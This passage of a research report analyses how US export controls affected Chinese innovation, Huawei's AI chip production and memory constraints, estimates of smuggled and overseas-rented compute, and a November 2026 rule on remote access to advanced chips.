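*Export controls and innovation performance* (Anwar, Hu and colleagues, 2024) matched sanctioned firms with similar unsanctioned ones and also found that sanctions stimulated innovation. *Export Restrictions and the Ripple Effect* (Liu, Ruan and Zheng, 2025, preliminary draft) reported more R&D and patents among sanctioned firms, their Chinese suppliers and other firms that had imported the same products. But *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D* (Hayakawa and Yang, 2025), using data from 2015 to 2022, found no increase in R&D, either in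 total or relative to firm size.

### Why the results conflict

Part of the disagreement probably arises because some studies examine controls on products and others examine sanctions on companies. Under the 2007 rule, an importer lost some of its inputs but could still buy other American goods and work with American researchers. All its Chinese competitors lost the same inputs, which created a market for anyone in China who could make them. A company on the Entity List loses access to nearly everything American, while its unsanctioned competitors keep theirs, and partners may avoid it for fear of breaking the law. It is reasonable to expect product controls to stimulate more innovation and company sanctions to do more damage. But this difference cannot fully explain the disagreement, because Anwar and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues also studied the Entity List and found increases.

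Cao and colleagues found that sanctioned firms lost less than others if they had the largest stocks of patents in their industries or worked in sectors where China was close to the technical level of the United States. The listed companies that Zhang and colleagues studied tend to be large and well financed, and may resemble these stronger firms, in which case both studies could be right about their own samples.

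*Sino-US S&T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examines patents that Chinese and American inventors filed in each other's countries from 2015 to 2020. It finds that US-China tensions reduced filings in only a limited number of fields, more often those in which the gap between the two countries was narrow. This seems to contradict the point about the technical frontier, but the study measured where knowledge stopped crossing the border, while Cao and colleagues measured how much sanctioned firms went on to invent. US policy may have the largest effect where China is close behind, and Chinese firms in those fields may also be the best able to continue alone.

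State subsidies could increase patenting even if the sanctions made no one more inventive. Anwar and colleagues examined government grants as one way sanctions might affect innovation. Grant-funded research belongs in the offset share only if Beijing gave the grant because of the sanctions. Companies can also file many minor patents to look innovative and win grants. In the 2007 study, private firms accounted for most of the increase, which is some evidence that direct state orders didn't cause it. However, the sample had too few state-owned firms to show whether they responded differently, and private firms can receive subsidies too.

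The effect of controls also depends on the time frame. Yu, Wang and Zhang's *Research on the Influence of Export Control on Chinese Enterprise Innovation*, which covers listed Chinese companies from 2010 to 2017, found that controls reduced innovation in the short term, partly by lowering the quality of imports and crowding out research budgets, but pushed firms to increase their own R&D in the long term. This fits the 2007 study, in which the response grew over six years, and the economic argument that substitution becomes easier with time. It doesn't fit the results of Zhang and colleagues, who found an increase within a few years.

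The effects of export controls in the years after 2018 are also hard to isolate because the United States was raising tariffs on Chinese goods at the same time. Ma, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of the US–China Trade War on Chinese Innovation*, found that greater exposure to these tariffs reduced Chinese patent filings. If sanctioned firms exported more to the United States than the firms in the comparison group, some of the decline that Cao and colleagues attribute to sanctions may be due to tariffs. Comparing firms within the same sector reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

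The loss of American research partners has the most direct support of these explanations, because it distinguishes the firms that declined from those that did not within a single dataset. The others rest mostly on comparisons between studies that differ in several ways. A better test would apply the same measures of innovation to product controls and company sanctions over the same years, and track subsidies to each firm. On current evidence, product controls probably did increase research by affected Chinese firms, while the average effect of sanctions on named companies could be positive or negative.

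### What patents and research budgets leave out

A company can do more research without replacing what it lost. For example, a manufacturer that used to buy an American component might now pay 50 engineers to design a worse one. Its R&D spending and patent filings would rise, but its products would be worse than before. The 49% rise in R&D spending after the 2007 rule therefore cannot be compared with the 55% fall in imports to calculate how much of the loss was offset. That would require data on the quantity and quality of the goods that Chinese firms made in place of the imports. Liu and colleagues leave open whether the extra innovation led to lasting technical progress or higher productivity.

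The lesson of 2007 may also apply poorly to AI chips. The restricted goods included many kinds of electrical equipment and machinery, and a capable Chinese engineering firm could probably have made some of them. Making a leading AI chip requires many specialised machines and materials, and lacking just one can hold up production, however many patents a company has on the others. On the other hand, China's chip industry now has far more money and experience than it did in 2007, so the response to the recent controls could be stronger.

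Patents are an even poorer guide to progress in AI models, because developers can keep a better training method secret or publish it in a paper without patenting it. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) instead measures the response in software by counting "forks", the copies that programmers make of a public software project to modify it. Around major US policy announcements, weekly forks per language-model project rose by 0.143 for projects associated with China and by 0.012 for those associated with the United States. After the 2022 controls, Chinese research also shifted towards methods that save compute, such as compressing models.

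This would be expected if the controls had pushed Chinese developers towards freely available models and cheaper methods, but Jin and colleagues present it as an association, not proof of cause. The increase in forks is also small, at about one extra copy per project every seven weeks. OpenAI released ChatGPT less than two months after the October 2022 controls and did not offer it in China, which gave Chinese programmers a separate reason to work on models they could run themselves.

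## Estimates of domestic chip production under controls

Analysts estimate China's AI chip output from the materials and machines used to make the chips, because patents and research budgets don't measure it. They concentrate on Huawei, which Morgan Stanley expected to take 62% of China's domestic AI chip market in 2026, according to The Next Web's *US export controls are pushing China’s AI chip industry away from GPUs*.

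### From wafers to finished chips

A chip factory prints circuits onto discs of silicon, called wafers, and cuts each wafer into rectangular dies. Only some of the dies work, and the share that do is the yield. A packaging plant then mounts the working processor dies beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and some of these packages fail too. The processor supply therefore allows this many chips:

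chips = wafers × dies per wafer × yield × packaging yield ÷ dies per chip

Huawei's newest AI chip, the Ascend 950, uses two dies of about 400 square millimetres each. A standard 300-millimetre wafer holds roughly 140 such dies. If 35% of the dies and 80% of the packages work, one wafer gives about 20 chips. In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, a study by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) expected SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, to have advanced capacity of 60,000 wafers a month in 2026. At 20 chips a wafer, a tenth of that capacity would supply enough processor dies for about 1.4 million chips a year.

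Chip output also depends on the supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Patel and colleagues expected CXMT, China's largest memory maker, to produce about 2 million stacks of HBM in 2026. Huawei's older 910C takes eight stacks, so this would be enough for about 250,000 of them. A company with processors for 1.4 million chips but memory for 250,000 can finish only 250,000, and more processor wafers would not increase that number. Within one chip design, the elasticity of substitution between processors and memory is zero, so Huawei can get around a shortage only by changing the design.

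Chipmakers rarely disclose their yields. Estimates of chip output multiply figures for wafers, yield and packaging, so errors compound. An analyst who overestimates each figure by 30% will get more than twice the true output.

### Huawei's output in 2026

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026: 750,000 of the 950PR, 430,000 of the 910C and 320,000 of the 950DT. The 950PR and 950DT have the same processor dies but different memory. To convert the chips to H100-equivalents (H100e), Epoch AI divides each chip's speed at 8-bit arithmetic by the H100's 1,979 trillion operations a second. Each Ascend 950 performs 1,000 trillion, or 0.51 H100e. The 910C does not support the same 8-bit format, so the comparison uses 16-bit arithmetic. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) puts the 910C's 16-bit speed at about 752 trillion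 operations a second. The H100 performs 989 trillion, so a 910C equals 0.76 H100e.

| Chip | Units | Source of memory | H100e per chip | Total H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 0.51 | 380,000 |
| 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 0.76 | 330,000 |
| 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM | 0.51 | 120,000 |
| 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM | 0.51 | 40,000 |
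| All | 1.5 million | | | 870,000 |

These rounded figures add up to slightly less than Epoch AI's own total of 880,000 H100e. Nvidia's output for the year is an estimated 5.9 million chips, or 23 million H100e. Huawei therefore makes about a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, and its average chip has 15% of the processing power of Nvidia's (0.59 H100e compared with 3.9). Huawei's total compute output is thus 3.8% of Nvidia's, or at most 6% at the extremes of Epoch AI's confidence intervals.

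The total of 1.5 million matches the number that the *Wall Street Journal* reported Huawei expected to ship. This is only weak confirmation, because half the total, the 750,000 950PRs, also comes from a press report of Huawei's plans. The estimate of smuggled memory is the least certain part. Epoch AI inferred it from unusual revenue at two Samsung distributors and calls it highly speculative.

Chip counts also overstate Huawei's growth. Its output nearly doubled from about 800,000 chips in 2025, but most of the 2025 chips were 910Cs, which each provide more compute than a 950. If the 2025 mix of chips was as Patel and colleagues estimated, Huawei's compute output rose by only about 60%.

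Chips with foreign HBM make up about 42% of the 2026 compute in the table. Without them, Huawei would make about 500,000 H100e, or 2.2% of Nvidia's output. Even that may be too high if Chinese HBM arrives late. Reuters' *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026) reported in late October that CXMT expected to begin limited production of HBM3E, an advanced type of HBM, within two months. Only 20 to 30% of its chips were usable, compared with around 70% at SK Hynix, the South Korean market leader. Epoch AI assumes it takes five months to go from starting a memory wafer to finishing an AI chip. If the 950DT depends on this memory, most of the 240,000 units with Chinese HBM would not appear until 2027, lowering the 2026 total by up to 14%.

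### Dies and memory from before the controls

Much of Huawei's 2025 output was built from foreign parts. Patel and colleagues report that Huawei had obtained, in violation of export controls, more than 2.9 million processor dies from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips. Huawei needed about 1.5 million dies for its 2025 output, so this stockpile could have covered all of 2024 and 2025, although SMIC made some of the dies.

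Huawei's suppliers stockpiled memory too. The controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) announced on 2 December 2024 gave companies until 31 December to comply. Patel and colleagues report that Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to China between those dates, and that the press had discussed the coming rule for months. China's total purchases reached 13 million stacks, enough for 1.6 million of Huawei's 910C chips. The 2025 production figures are therefore poor evidence of what Chinese factories could make on their own.

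Patel and colleagues expected output to fall once the stockpile ran out. In September 2025, they forecast that Huawei could not make 1 million chips in 2026 without more foreign HBM. Epoch AI's estimate for chips with Chinese HBM is close to Patel and colleagues' forecast of 250,000 to 300,000. The total is much higher because some foreign memory remained and because Huawei redesigned half its chips to work without HBM.

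### Slower memory and smaller dies

Huawei intends the redesigned chip, the 950PR, for processing prompts, the part of a model's work that depends least on fast memory. The model processes many of the prompt's tokens (words or parts of words) together, so the chip does many calculations with each piece of data it fetches. The model then generates its answer one token at a time, and the chip has to fetch the model's parameters again and again, so memory speed limits the pace. The 950PR's memory, which Epoch AI thinks is close to a cheap, low-power type called LPDDR, moves 1.6 terabytes a second, half as much as the 910C's. Huawei puts the scarce HBM in the 950DT, which moves 4 terabytes a second and handles answer generation and training.

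This substitution means that half of Huawei's output now suits a narrower range of work. It also replaced only a modest part of the output lost to the HBM controls. Patel and colleagues estimated that with unlimited HBM, Huawei could have made more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026, or at least 3.8 million H100e. With Chinese HBM alone and no redesign, it would have made about 300,000, or 230,000 H100e. Epoch AI's figure of 880,000 H100e implies that slower memory, stockpiling and smuggling together offset at most 18% of that loss. The 950PR accounts for 11 of those 18 percentage points.

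This result depends heavily on the forecast of 5 million, which describes what Chinese factories could have made. Customers might have bought fewer. If Huawei had sold only half that many, the offset share would be 39%. The 300,000 baseline is also imperfect, because CXMT moved into HBM partly in response to the controls.

Huawei also made its processor dies smaller. Defects are scattered across a wafer, so the chance that a die has none falls exponentially as its area grows. Epoch AI illustrates this with a defect rate at which 70% of phone processors measuring 137 square millimetres would work, but only 12% of dies measuring 800 square millimetres. At that rate, 18% of the 910C's 665-square-millimetre dies would work, compared with 35% of the 950's 400-square-millimetre dies. A wafer would then yield about 14 working dies of the larger size or 49 of the smaller, so the smaller dies would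 provide about twice the working area of silicon. However, each 950 contains 40% less processor silicon than a 910C. Actual yields may differ. Blablová and Rahman cite reports of less than 50% for SMIC's comparable process and 90% for TSMC's.

Prices show how valuable fast memory has become. Reuters' *China’s AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites* (2026) reported that Huawei was quoting more than 250,000 yuan ($37,255) for a 950DT, while the 950PR sold for just over 80,000 yuan. The two chips have the same processor dies, so memory probably accounts for most of the price difference. Chinese companies were paying several times the foreign price for high-bandwidth memory on the grey market.

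Epoch AI had assumed a price of $20,000 for the 950DT. At that price, a dollar spent on 950DTs would buy as much memory bandwidth as a dollar spent on Nvidia's B300, but only 30% as much processing power. At the reported price, it buys about half as much bandwidth and a sixth as much processing power as a dollar spent on the B300.

### Linking more chips together

Huawei compensates for weaker processors mainly by connecting more of them. It describes its strategy as building very large systems with the manufacturing processes "practically available to the Chinese mainland". Its CloudMatrix 384 joins 384 910C chips across 16 racks through fast optical connections. Nvidia's equivalent system, the NVL72, joins 72 chips in one rack.

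The 384 Huawei chips can perform 289 quadrillion 16-bit operations a second, compared with 162 quadrillion for 72 of Nvidia's B200s, according to figures from Blablová and Rahman. Huawei's system is therefore 1.8 times as fast on paper, but it needs 5.3 times as many chips, which together use 3.7 times as much electricity. A buyer with plenty of electricity may accept this.

Connecting chips becomes harder as the system grows. In the CloudMatrix 384, every chip can exchange data with the others at full speed at the same time. Huawei cannot maintain this in its next system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, which has 8,192 chips and is planned for late 2026. It groups 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a pod and 8 pods in the system. Data travelling between pods passes through shared links, where congestion can slow it. Huawei advertises how much data each chip can send into the network but has not published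 the speed between distant chips, so outsiders cannot judge how well the full system performs.

Such a system works best when software can keep most communication local. "Mixture of experts" models suit it well because they contain many smaller networks and use only a few of them for each token. Spreading these networks over many chips leaves each chip less to store and run. However, Huawei's CANN software is much less mature than Nvidia's CUDA. Blablová and Rahman found in 2025 that Chinese developers complained of crashes and poor documentation, and that many used Huawei chips to run models while saving their Nvidia chips for training. H100e figures leave out these problems, so they probably overstate Huawei's usable compute.

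Linking chips also does not add to the limited supply. An 8,192-chip system may let one developer train a larger model, but it leaves 8,192 fewer chips for other developers.

### Stacking processors

In the longer term, Huawei plans to stack processor dies on top of each other, a method it calls LogicFolding. Two layers of transistors fit in the area of one, so Huawei could pack them more densely without better printing machines. It is starting with phone processors in 2026 and plans to bring the method to its AI chips in 2030. For the phone chip, it reports 54% more transistors per unit of area and either a 13% higher top speed or, when the chip runs more slowly, 41% less power.

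Stacking large AI chips is much harder than stacking phone chips. Both dies in a stack have to work, and larger dies are more likely to have defects. At the defect rate Epoch AI uses as an illustration, about half of two-die stacks of phone processors would work, compared with only about 1% of stacks of 800-square-millimetre dies. AI chips also produce far more heat. Nvidia is expected to stack its dies in 2028, two years before Huawei, using a much denser manufacturing process.

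Export controls probably influenced this choice of method. The controls don't cover most of the machines that join the dies together. China's share of sales at Besi, a Dutch maker of such machines, rose from about 27% in the first half of 2025 to 45% in the fourth quarter. Epoch AI treats this as a noisy signal, since Chinese memory makers use similar machines.

### Controls on chips, memory and machines

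A ban on finished chips takes effect as soon as shipments stop, but it also gives domestic chipmakers a protected market. Controls on memory and chipmaking machines limit how much those chipmakers can supply. If a government restricted only finished chips, domestic chipmakers could supply far more.

Stockpiled chipmaking equipment lasts longer than stockpiled high-bandwidth memory (HBM), because each stack of HBM is used up in a single chip. Epoch AI expects the HBM that China bought before the controls to run out in 2026. Patel and colleagues found that Chinese companies ordered years' worth of equipment during the gaps of six months or more before Japan and the Netherlands matched new US rules. These orders help explain the rise in equipment exports that Bonnet and colleagues measured.

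The memory controls mainly limit the number of chips, while the lithography controls limit each chip's performance. SMIC has no extreme-ultraviolet machines, and its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, compared with 224 million for the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for its 2026 chips. SMIC's next process should increase density by only about 20%, yet Huawei plans to quadruple the performance of its AI chips between the 950 and the 970, due in late 2028. Most of that gain has to come from larger dies or more dies per package, both of which raise the risk of failure.

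Memory should become less scarce first. SemiAnalysis expects CXMT to raise its HBM production from 30,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026 to 100,000 at the end of 2028. Epoch AI used these figures to compare Nvidia's output with what Huawei could produce using only Chinese HBM. In this comparison, Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM in 2026 and 2.7 times as much processing power per gigabyte, so it produces nearly 200 times as much compute. By 2028 it has only 11 times as much usable HBM but 9 times as much processing power per gigabyte, so it still produces about 100 times as much compute. Huawei would then make the equivalent of about 1 million H100s a year.

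Output could grow much faster after that. In an optimistic scenario for 2030, Epoch AI puts Huawei's production at 12 to 18 million H100e, at least a hundred times what Chinese HBM supports in 2026. The calculation is rough and relies on a chip whose specifications Huawei has not published. Even 18 million would be less than Nvidia's output in 2026, which would leave Huawei's production more than four years behind.

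Transistor density will probably take longer to catch up. Epoch AI doubts that China will have its own advanced lithography machines before 2030. Chinese scientists have reportedly built a prototype with parts from older ASML machines, but a prototype is far from a machine that can make thousands of wafers a day. *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*, quotes a Chinese industry expert who also calls the most advanced lithography machines a remaining bottleneck. The expert's statement carries some weight because the article otherwise emphasises China's progress.

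Peddie (2026) reports in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* that Huawei moved the planned release of the training version of its Ascend 960 forward by nine months. But Huawei admitted that supply could not keep up with demand, and releasing a design earlier does not increase the supply of memory.

### More optimistic estimates

SMIC's spare capacity is the best reason to think Chinese output could exceed these forecasts. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC's advanced capacity to reach 80,000 wafers a month in 2027, and called this estimate conservative. Huawei was also building its own factories and spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024, up from almost nothing in 2022. If CXMT solves its yield problems early, or if new methods let AI models run well on slower memory, China could quickly turn its spare processor capacity into finished chips.

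Figures for SMIC's total capacity are less relevant. Tao reports 1.12 million wafers a month at the end of September 2026, but this figure is expressed in smaller wafers, which have less than half the area of standard ones. The total is equivalent to about 500,000 standard wafers a month, and only about an eighth of that is advanced capacity if the estimate by Patel and colleagues is right.

Morgan Stanley found that Huawei's Ascend 950 and the 690 from Cambricon, another Chinese chip designer, produce 50 to 150% more tokens per second than Nvidia's H20, The Next Web reported in May 2026. This is good evidence that Chinese companies no longer need the H20, but by 2026 US rules also allowed the more powerful H200. The Ascend 950 has about half the H200's processing power at 8-bit precision.

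Market share is an even more misleading measure of production. CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* cites a forecast that domestic companies will supply 50% of China's AI chips in 2026, and Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* reports a higher one. If China bought 90 foreign chips and 10 domestic ones in a year, and the foreign sales then stopped, the domestic share would rise from 10% to 100% without any increase in domestic production. Chinese companies could therefore supply 90% of their home market while producing less than 4% as much as Nvidia.

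The comparison with Nvidia also depends on whether output is measured in processing power or memory bandwidth. With only Chinese HBM, Huawei's 2028 output would be about 1% of Nvidia's in processing power and 3.2% in bandwidth. Bandwidth is the better measure of capacity for generating answers to users, and processing power is the better measure for most training. Analysts who accept the same production figures can still disagree about how well China is doing if they compare different chips or use different measures.

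Some disagreements about domestic production are factual. Blablová and Rahman cited reports that Huawei made 200,000 of its 910B chips in 2024, while Patel and colleagues put its total AI chip output that year at 507,000, most of them 910Bs. The estimates for 2026 depend on CXMT's yields and the amount of smuggled memory, neither of which outsiders can observe directly. Better data on both would narrow the range of estimates more than further argument about chip specifications.

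### Production without the controls

According to CSIS, China began chip programmes in 2014 and 2015, long before the controls, that aimed to supply 70% of its chips from domestic factories by 2025. They reached about 30%. Chinese customers were reluctant to buy domestic products because foreign ones were better.

CSIS, a think tank in Washington, argues that the controls led to extra orders for Chinese suppliers, which gave them money and practical experience that subsidies alone had not provided. Customers who feared losing foreign supplies began to buy Chinese chips and machines. The government also reportedly told telecom companies to remove all foreign chips from their networks by 2027, and told other companies to choose domestic products even when these were less advanced.

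Sales of chipmaking equipment fit this account. Chinese toolmakers had 10 to 15% of their home market before the controls and 35% in 2025. If they had gained all of that initial share between 2014 and 2021 and then continued at the same pace, they would have reached 16 to 24% by 2025. The remaining 11 to 19 percentage points are a rough estimate of the growth above that trend, though the controls need not explain all of it. CSIS thinks the gains probably came from equipment for older chips, so they are weak evidence about AI chips.

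Eric Xu, Huawei's chairman at the time, said that export controls had forced the company to build a domestic supply chain, according to Forrester's *Huawei Connect 2025*. Xu had an interest in presenting Huawei as a dependable supplier to customers worried about sanctions, but the company's heavy spending on factories after 2022 fits his claim. It is less clear whether the controls led CXMT to develop HBM3E. CXMT began that work as early as 2024, according to Reuters, when a worldwide AI boom was already giving memory makers a strong reason to do so.

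The controls also stopped the production of some Chinese chips. In 2022 the Chinese company Biren released the BR100, which on paper was slightly faster than Nvidia's H100 at 16-bit arithmetic. Biren relied on TSMC to make it, and export restrictions kept it from reaching large-scale production. Huawei lost legal access to TSMC as well. Without any controls, Huawei could probably have made better chips in larger numbers, using Taiwanese processors and South Korean memory, but it would have had to compete with Nvidia, which had about 90% of China's AI chip market before the controls. SMIC and CXMT would probably have made fewer parts for AI chips if there had been no controls.

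A rough calculation gives an upper limit on the share of compute lost to the controls that domestic chips have replaced. Reuters puts China's AI chip market at $50 billion, which would buy 1.25 million Nvidia B300s at $40,000 each, equal to about 3.2 million H100e at 16-bit precision. Huawei's 2026 output is 28% of that amount. If its 62% market share also applied to compute, all Chinese chipmakers together would reach about 45%. These figures assume that China would have made no AI chips without the controls, but Huawei released its first Ascend 910 in 2019. The true share is therefore lower, and it could even be negative if the loss of TSMC and foreign HBM has reduced Chinese production by more than protection from Nvidia has increased it.

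## Smuggled chips, rented data centres and rival models' outputs

Besides using domestic chips, Chinese developers use foreign computing power in ways the chip controls were meant to prevent or did not cover. Smugglers bring restricted Nvidia chips into China, and Chinese companies rent the same chips in data centres abroad. Developers also train their models on the outputs of American models, so they benefit from computation that an American company has already paid for. All of this is harder to measure than Huawei's production, because smugglers hide their sales and cloud companies do not publish lists of their customers.

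### Estimates of smuggling

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3% of the world's AI compute and roughly a third of the compute inside China. Including about a million H100e rented abroad in China's total would lower the smuggled share to just under a quarter.

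The estimate combines two ways of counting the same chips. One uses indictments and press investigations to count chips diverted from the legitimate supply chain. Public allegations from 2024 and 2025 add up to about 282,000 H100e. Epoch AI lowered this number because some allegations may be false and some of the chips may never have reached China, then raised it to account for undetected smuggling, which gave a median of 530,000 H100e.

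Resale evidence comes from the grey market inside China. *Wall Street Journal* and *New York Times* reporters each found between 70 and 100 sellers in 2024. Epoch AI estimated annual sales by multiplying a range of 38 to 150 dealers by a range of about 200 to 12,000 chips per dealer. For example, 75 dealers selling 1,600 chips each would sell 120,000 a year. With an allowance for buyers who don't use dealers and a similar calculation for 2025, its median estimate was 700,000 H100e.

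Both calculations are simulations that repeatedly draw random values for each uncertain input. Epoch AI averaged the draws, with more weight on diversion, and got a narrower range than either method gives alone. The narrower range is fully justified only if the two methods' errors are independent, and they may not be. Some of the chips that reporters saw on sale in China could be the same ones that prosecutors say were diverted. The true range of uncertainty is therefore probably somewhat wider than the published one.

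Most of that uncertainty comes from the detection rate, which is the share of diverted chips that investigators and journalists have found. Epoch AI assumes this rate is between 10% and 80%, with a best guess of 25%. If the known cases amounted to 100,000 chips, the total would be 125,000 at a rate of 80%, 400,000 at 25% and 1 million at 10%. Nobody can observe the rate directly, and Epoch AI based its best guess partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud.

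Two cases account for nearly 90% of the alleged diversion. US prosecutors accuse employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips to a front company, but the indictment explicitly states only that $510 million worth of servers reached China. The other case concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company. It imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found about 86,000 when it checked the company's sites. Megaspeed says it complies with all applicable laws, according to AsiaOne's *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026). If the missing 50,000 chips are in another data centre outside China, they should not count towards the smuggling total.

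Earlier estimates are lower but compatible. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, put the 2024 total at about 140,000 chips (CNAS (2025)). ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published in 2026, estimated 452,000 H100e through 2025. Epoch AI's total is 47% higher than ChinaTalk's in H100e but only 23% higher in number of chips, mainly because Epoch assumes more of the chips were B200s, each about 2.5 times as fast as an H100. The studies' agreement is weak confirmation, since the two later ones both built on the CNAS method. One event can also change the estimates considerably. ChinaTalk raised its estimate for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e after the Supermicro case became public.

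Customs records provide a more independent check on the smuggling estimates. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. At the price implied by the Supermicro allegations, the difference would buy about 180,000 H100e. Trade statistics can disagree for innocent reasons, but a gap this large makes it less likely that the estimates rest on a few exaggerated stories.

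Purchases by identified users are far smaller. C4ADS (2026), an American research organisation, found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026. This count is a poor guide to the total, because most commercial buyers do not publish their purchases. However, most of the institutions had ties to the government and the defence industry. A control meant to keep chips out of military research could fail even if smuggling were too small to affect the training of large commercial models.

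The controls clearly caused most of this smuggling, since few buyers would pay a premium for a chip they could buy legally. In two documented deals, the resale prices were 28% and 106% above the manufacturer's price. In about three months after the United States began requiring licences for the H20 in April 2025, smugglers sold more than $1 billion of AI chips in China, the *Financial Times* reported. Epoch AI estimates that smuggled compute tripled between 2024 and 2025, from 159,000 to 480,000 H100 equivalents. The number of chips rose by only two thirds, so much of the growth came from faster chips.

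Nearly all the smuggled compute therefore counts towards the offset share. But buyers get less for their money, and ChinaTalk points out that Nvidia would not service a large cluster of smuggled chips if it broke down.

### Why Chinese companies could rent chips abroad

US export rules apply when goods, software or technology cross a border or change hands. A company that rents computing power receives only the results of its calculations, while the chips stay where they are. The Bureau of Industry and Security issued an opinion in 2009 that its rules did not cover providing computing capacity, and repeated this view in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not buy an H100 could therefore rent thousands of them. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes that this was legal even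 if the data centre was in the United States.

The US government tried several times to change this. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 placed some limits on cloud access, but the Trump administration announced that May that it would not enforce the rule. The House of Representatives passed a separate bill on remote access. In August 2026 a US agency was still working out which Chinese companies rented Nvidia chips abroad (Stanciuc, 2026, *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*).

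Large cloud companies were investing more than $21 billion in AI infrastructure in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, and the Carnegie Endowment expected much of the capacity to go to Chinese customers on contracts of five to seven years. Such a contract covers most of a chip's useful life, so it gives the customer almost everything that ownership would.

### Estimates of rented compute

ChinaTalk estimated that Chinese companies had access to about 1.03 million H100e abroad, with a 90% range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. This was more than its estimates for smuggled chips, legal imports or domestic production. It added up known and suspected data centres, then multiplied the total to allow for those it had missed. The largest uncertainty was a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, involving the American cloud company Oracle and ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. None of the four major American cloud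 providers would tell ChinaTalk how much of their compute served Chinese companies.

The Institute for Progress, another US think tank, projected in October 2026 that rented compute would grow from about 1 million H100e in 2026 to 2.8 million by the end of 2027 (ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026)). Rented compute would then make up about a third of China's AI compute, according to ABC News' *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (2026). Together, these figures imply a Chinese total of more than 8 million H100e, about three times ChinaTalk's estimate from earlier in 2026.

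| Source | What it counts | Central estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | Chips smuggled in 2024 | 140,000 chips | 20,000 to 800,000 |
| ChinaTalk | Compute smuggled through 2025 | 452,000 H100e | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | Compute smuggled through 2025 | 660,000 H100e | 290,000 to 1.6 million |
| ChinaTalk | Compute rented abroad, early 2026 | 1.03 million H100e | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
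| Institute for Progress | Compute rented abroad in 2026 | 1 million H100e | – |
| Institute for Progress | Compute rented abroad by the end of 2027 | 2.8 million H100e | – |

The two estimates for 2026 agree less closely than they seem to. ChinaTalk published its figure early in the year and Chinese companies kept adding capacity, so if the figure was right, the total should have been well above 1 million by December. Either ChinaTalk allowed too much for data centres it had missed, or the Institute for Progress counted more cautiously. ChinaTalk's range is wide enough to include both possibilities.

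The distance between China and the data centre makes little difference to training, because almost all the communication takes place between chips in the same cluster. ChinaTalk's argument that the delay in sending data over that distance would probably prevent Chinese companies from using these chips for large-scale training is therefore unconvincing. ABC News reported that Chinese companies did train models on rented chips abroad. Chinese restrictions on sending user data out of the country may be a greater obstacle.

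Rented chips can replace lost imports almost one for one, but not every rented chip replaces an import. Alibaba and ByteDance have customers outside China and would need some foreign data centres even if Nvidia could sell them any chip. Only the capacity that they would otherwise have installed in China offsets the restrictions, and no public estimate separates it from the rest.

### What the November 2026 rule restricts

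The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if the sender knows it will provide a "significant volume" of computing power to Chinese companies. The requirement covers companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China (including Hong Kong), Macau or any other country under a US arms embargo, so it also applies when the data centre's customer is a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary.

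According to Morrison Foerster, a significant volume means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the limit is about 760 H100s. The bureau adds together data centres that are networked to work as one. A cluster of 760 H100s running for 90 days at 40% of its rated 16-bit speed would perform about 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly a quarter of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. A Chinese company can therefore still rent enough unlicensed compute to train a modest model or run experiments, but not enough to compete with the largest developers.

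The rule also applies to chips that have already left the United States. If a data centre starts serving Chinese companies above the limit, its owner or operator needs a licence for the change of use. Data centres that did so before the rule have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". That penalty threatens the operator's supply of new chips, so it should have the most effect on operators that plan to expand.

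Chinese companies may still rent above the limit with a licence. The bureau will review applications case by case instead of presuming denial, so the effect depends on how many it approves. Commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos shown to users of a shop or social network, are exempt from the requirement. ByteDance may benefit, but the exemption would not cover training a general-purpose language model.

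To curb smuggling, the rule also requires exporters to get a licence before shipping advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the Bureau of Industry and Security sees a high risk of diversion. Companies with US headquarters are exempt if the exporter meets reporting requirements. The rule makes it harder for chip designers in restricted countries to have advanced processors made by foreign factories, and it formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule.

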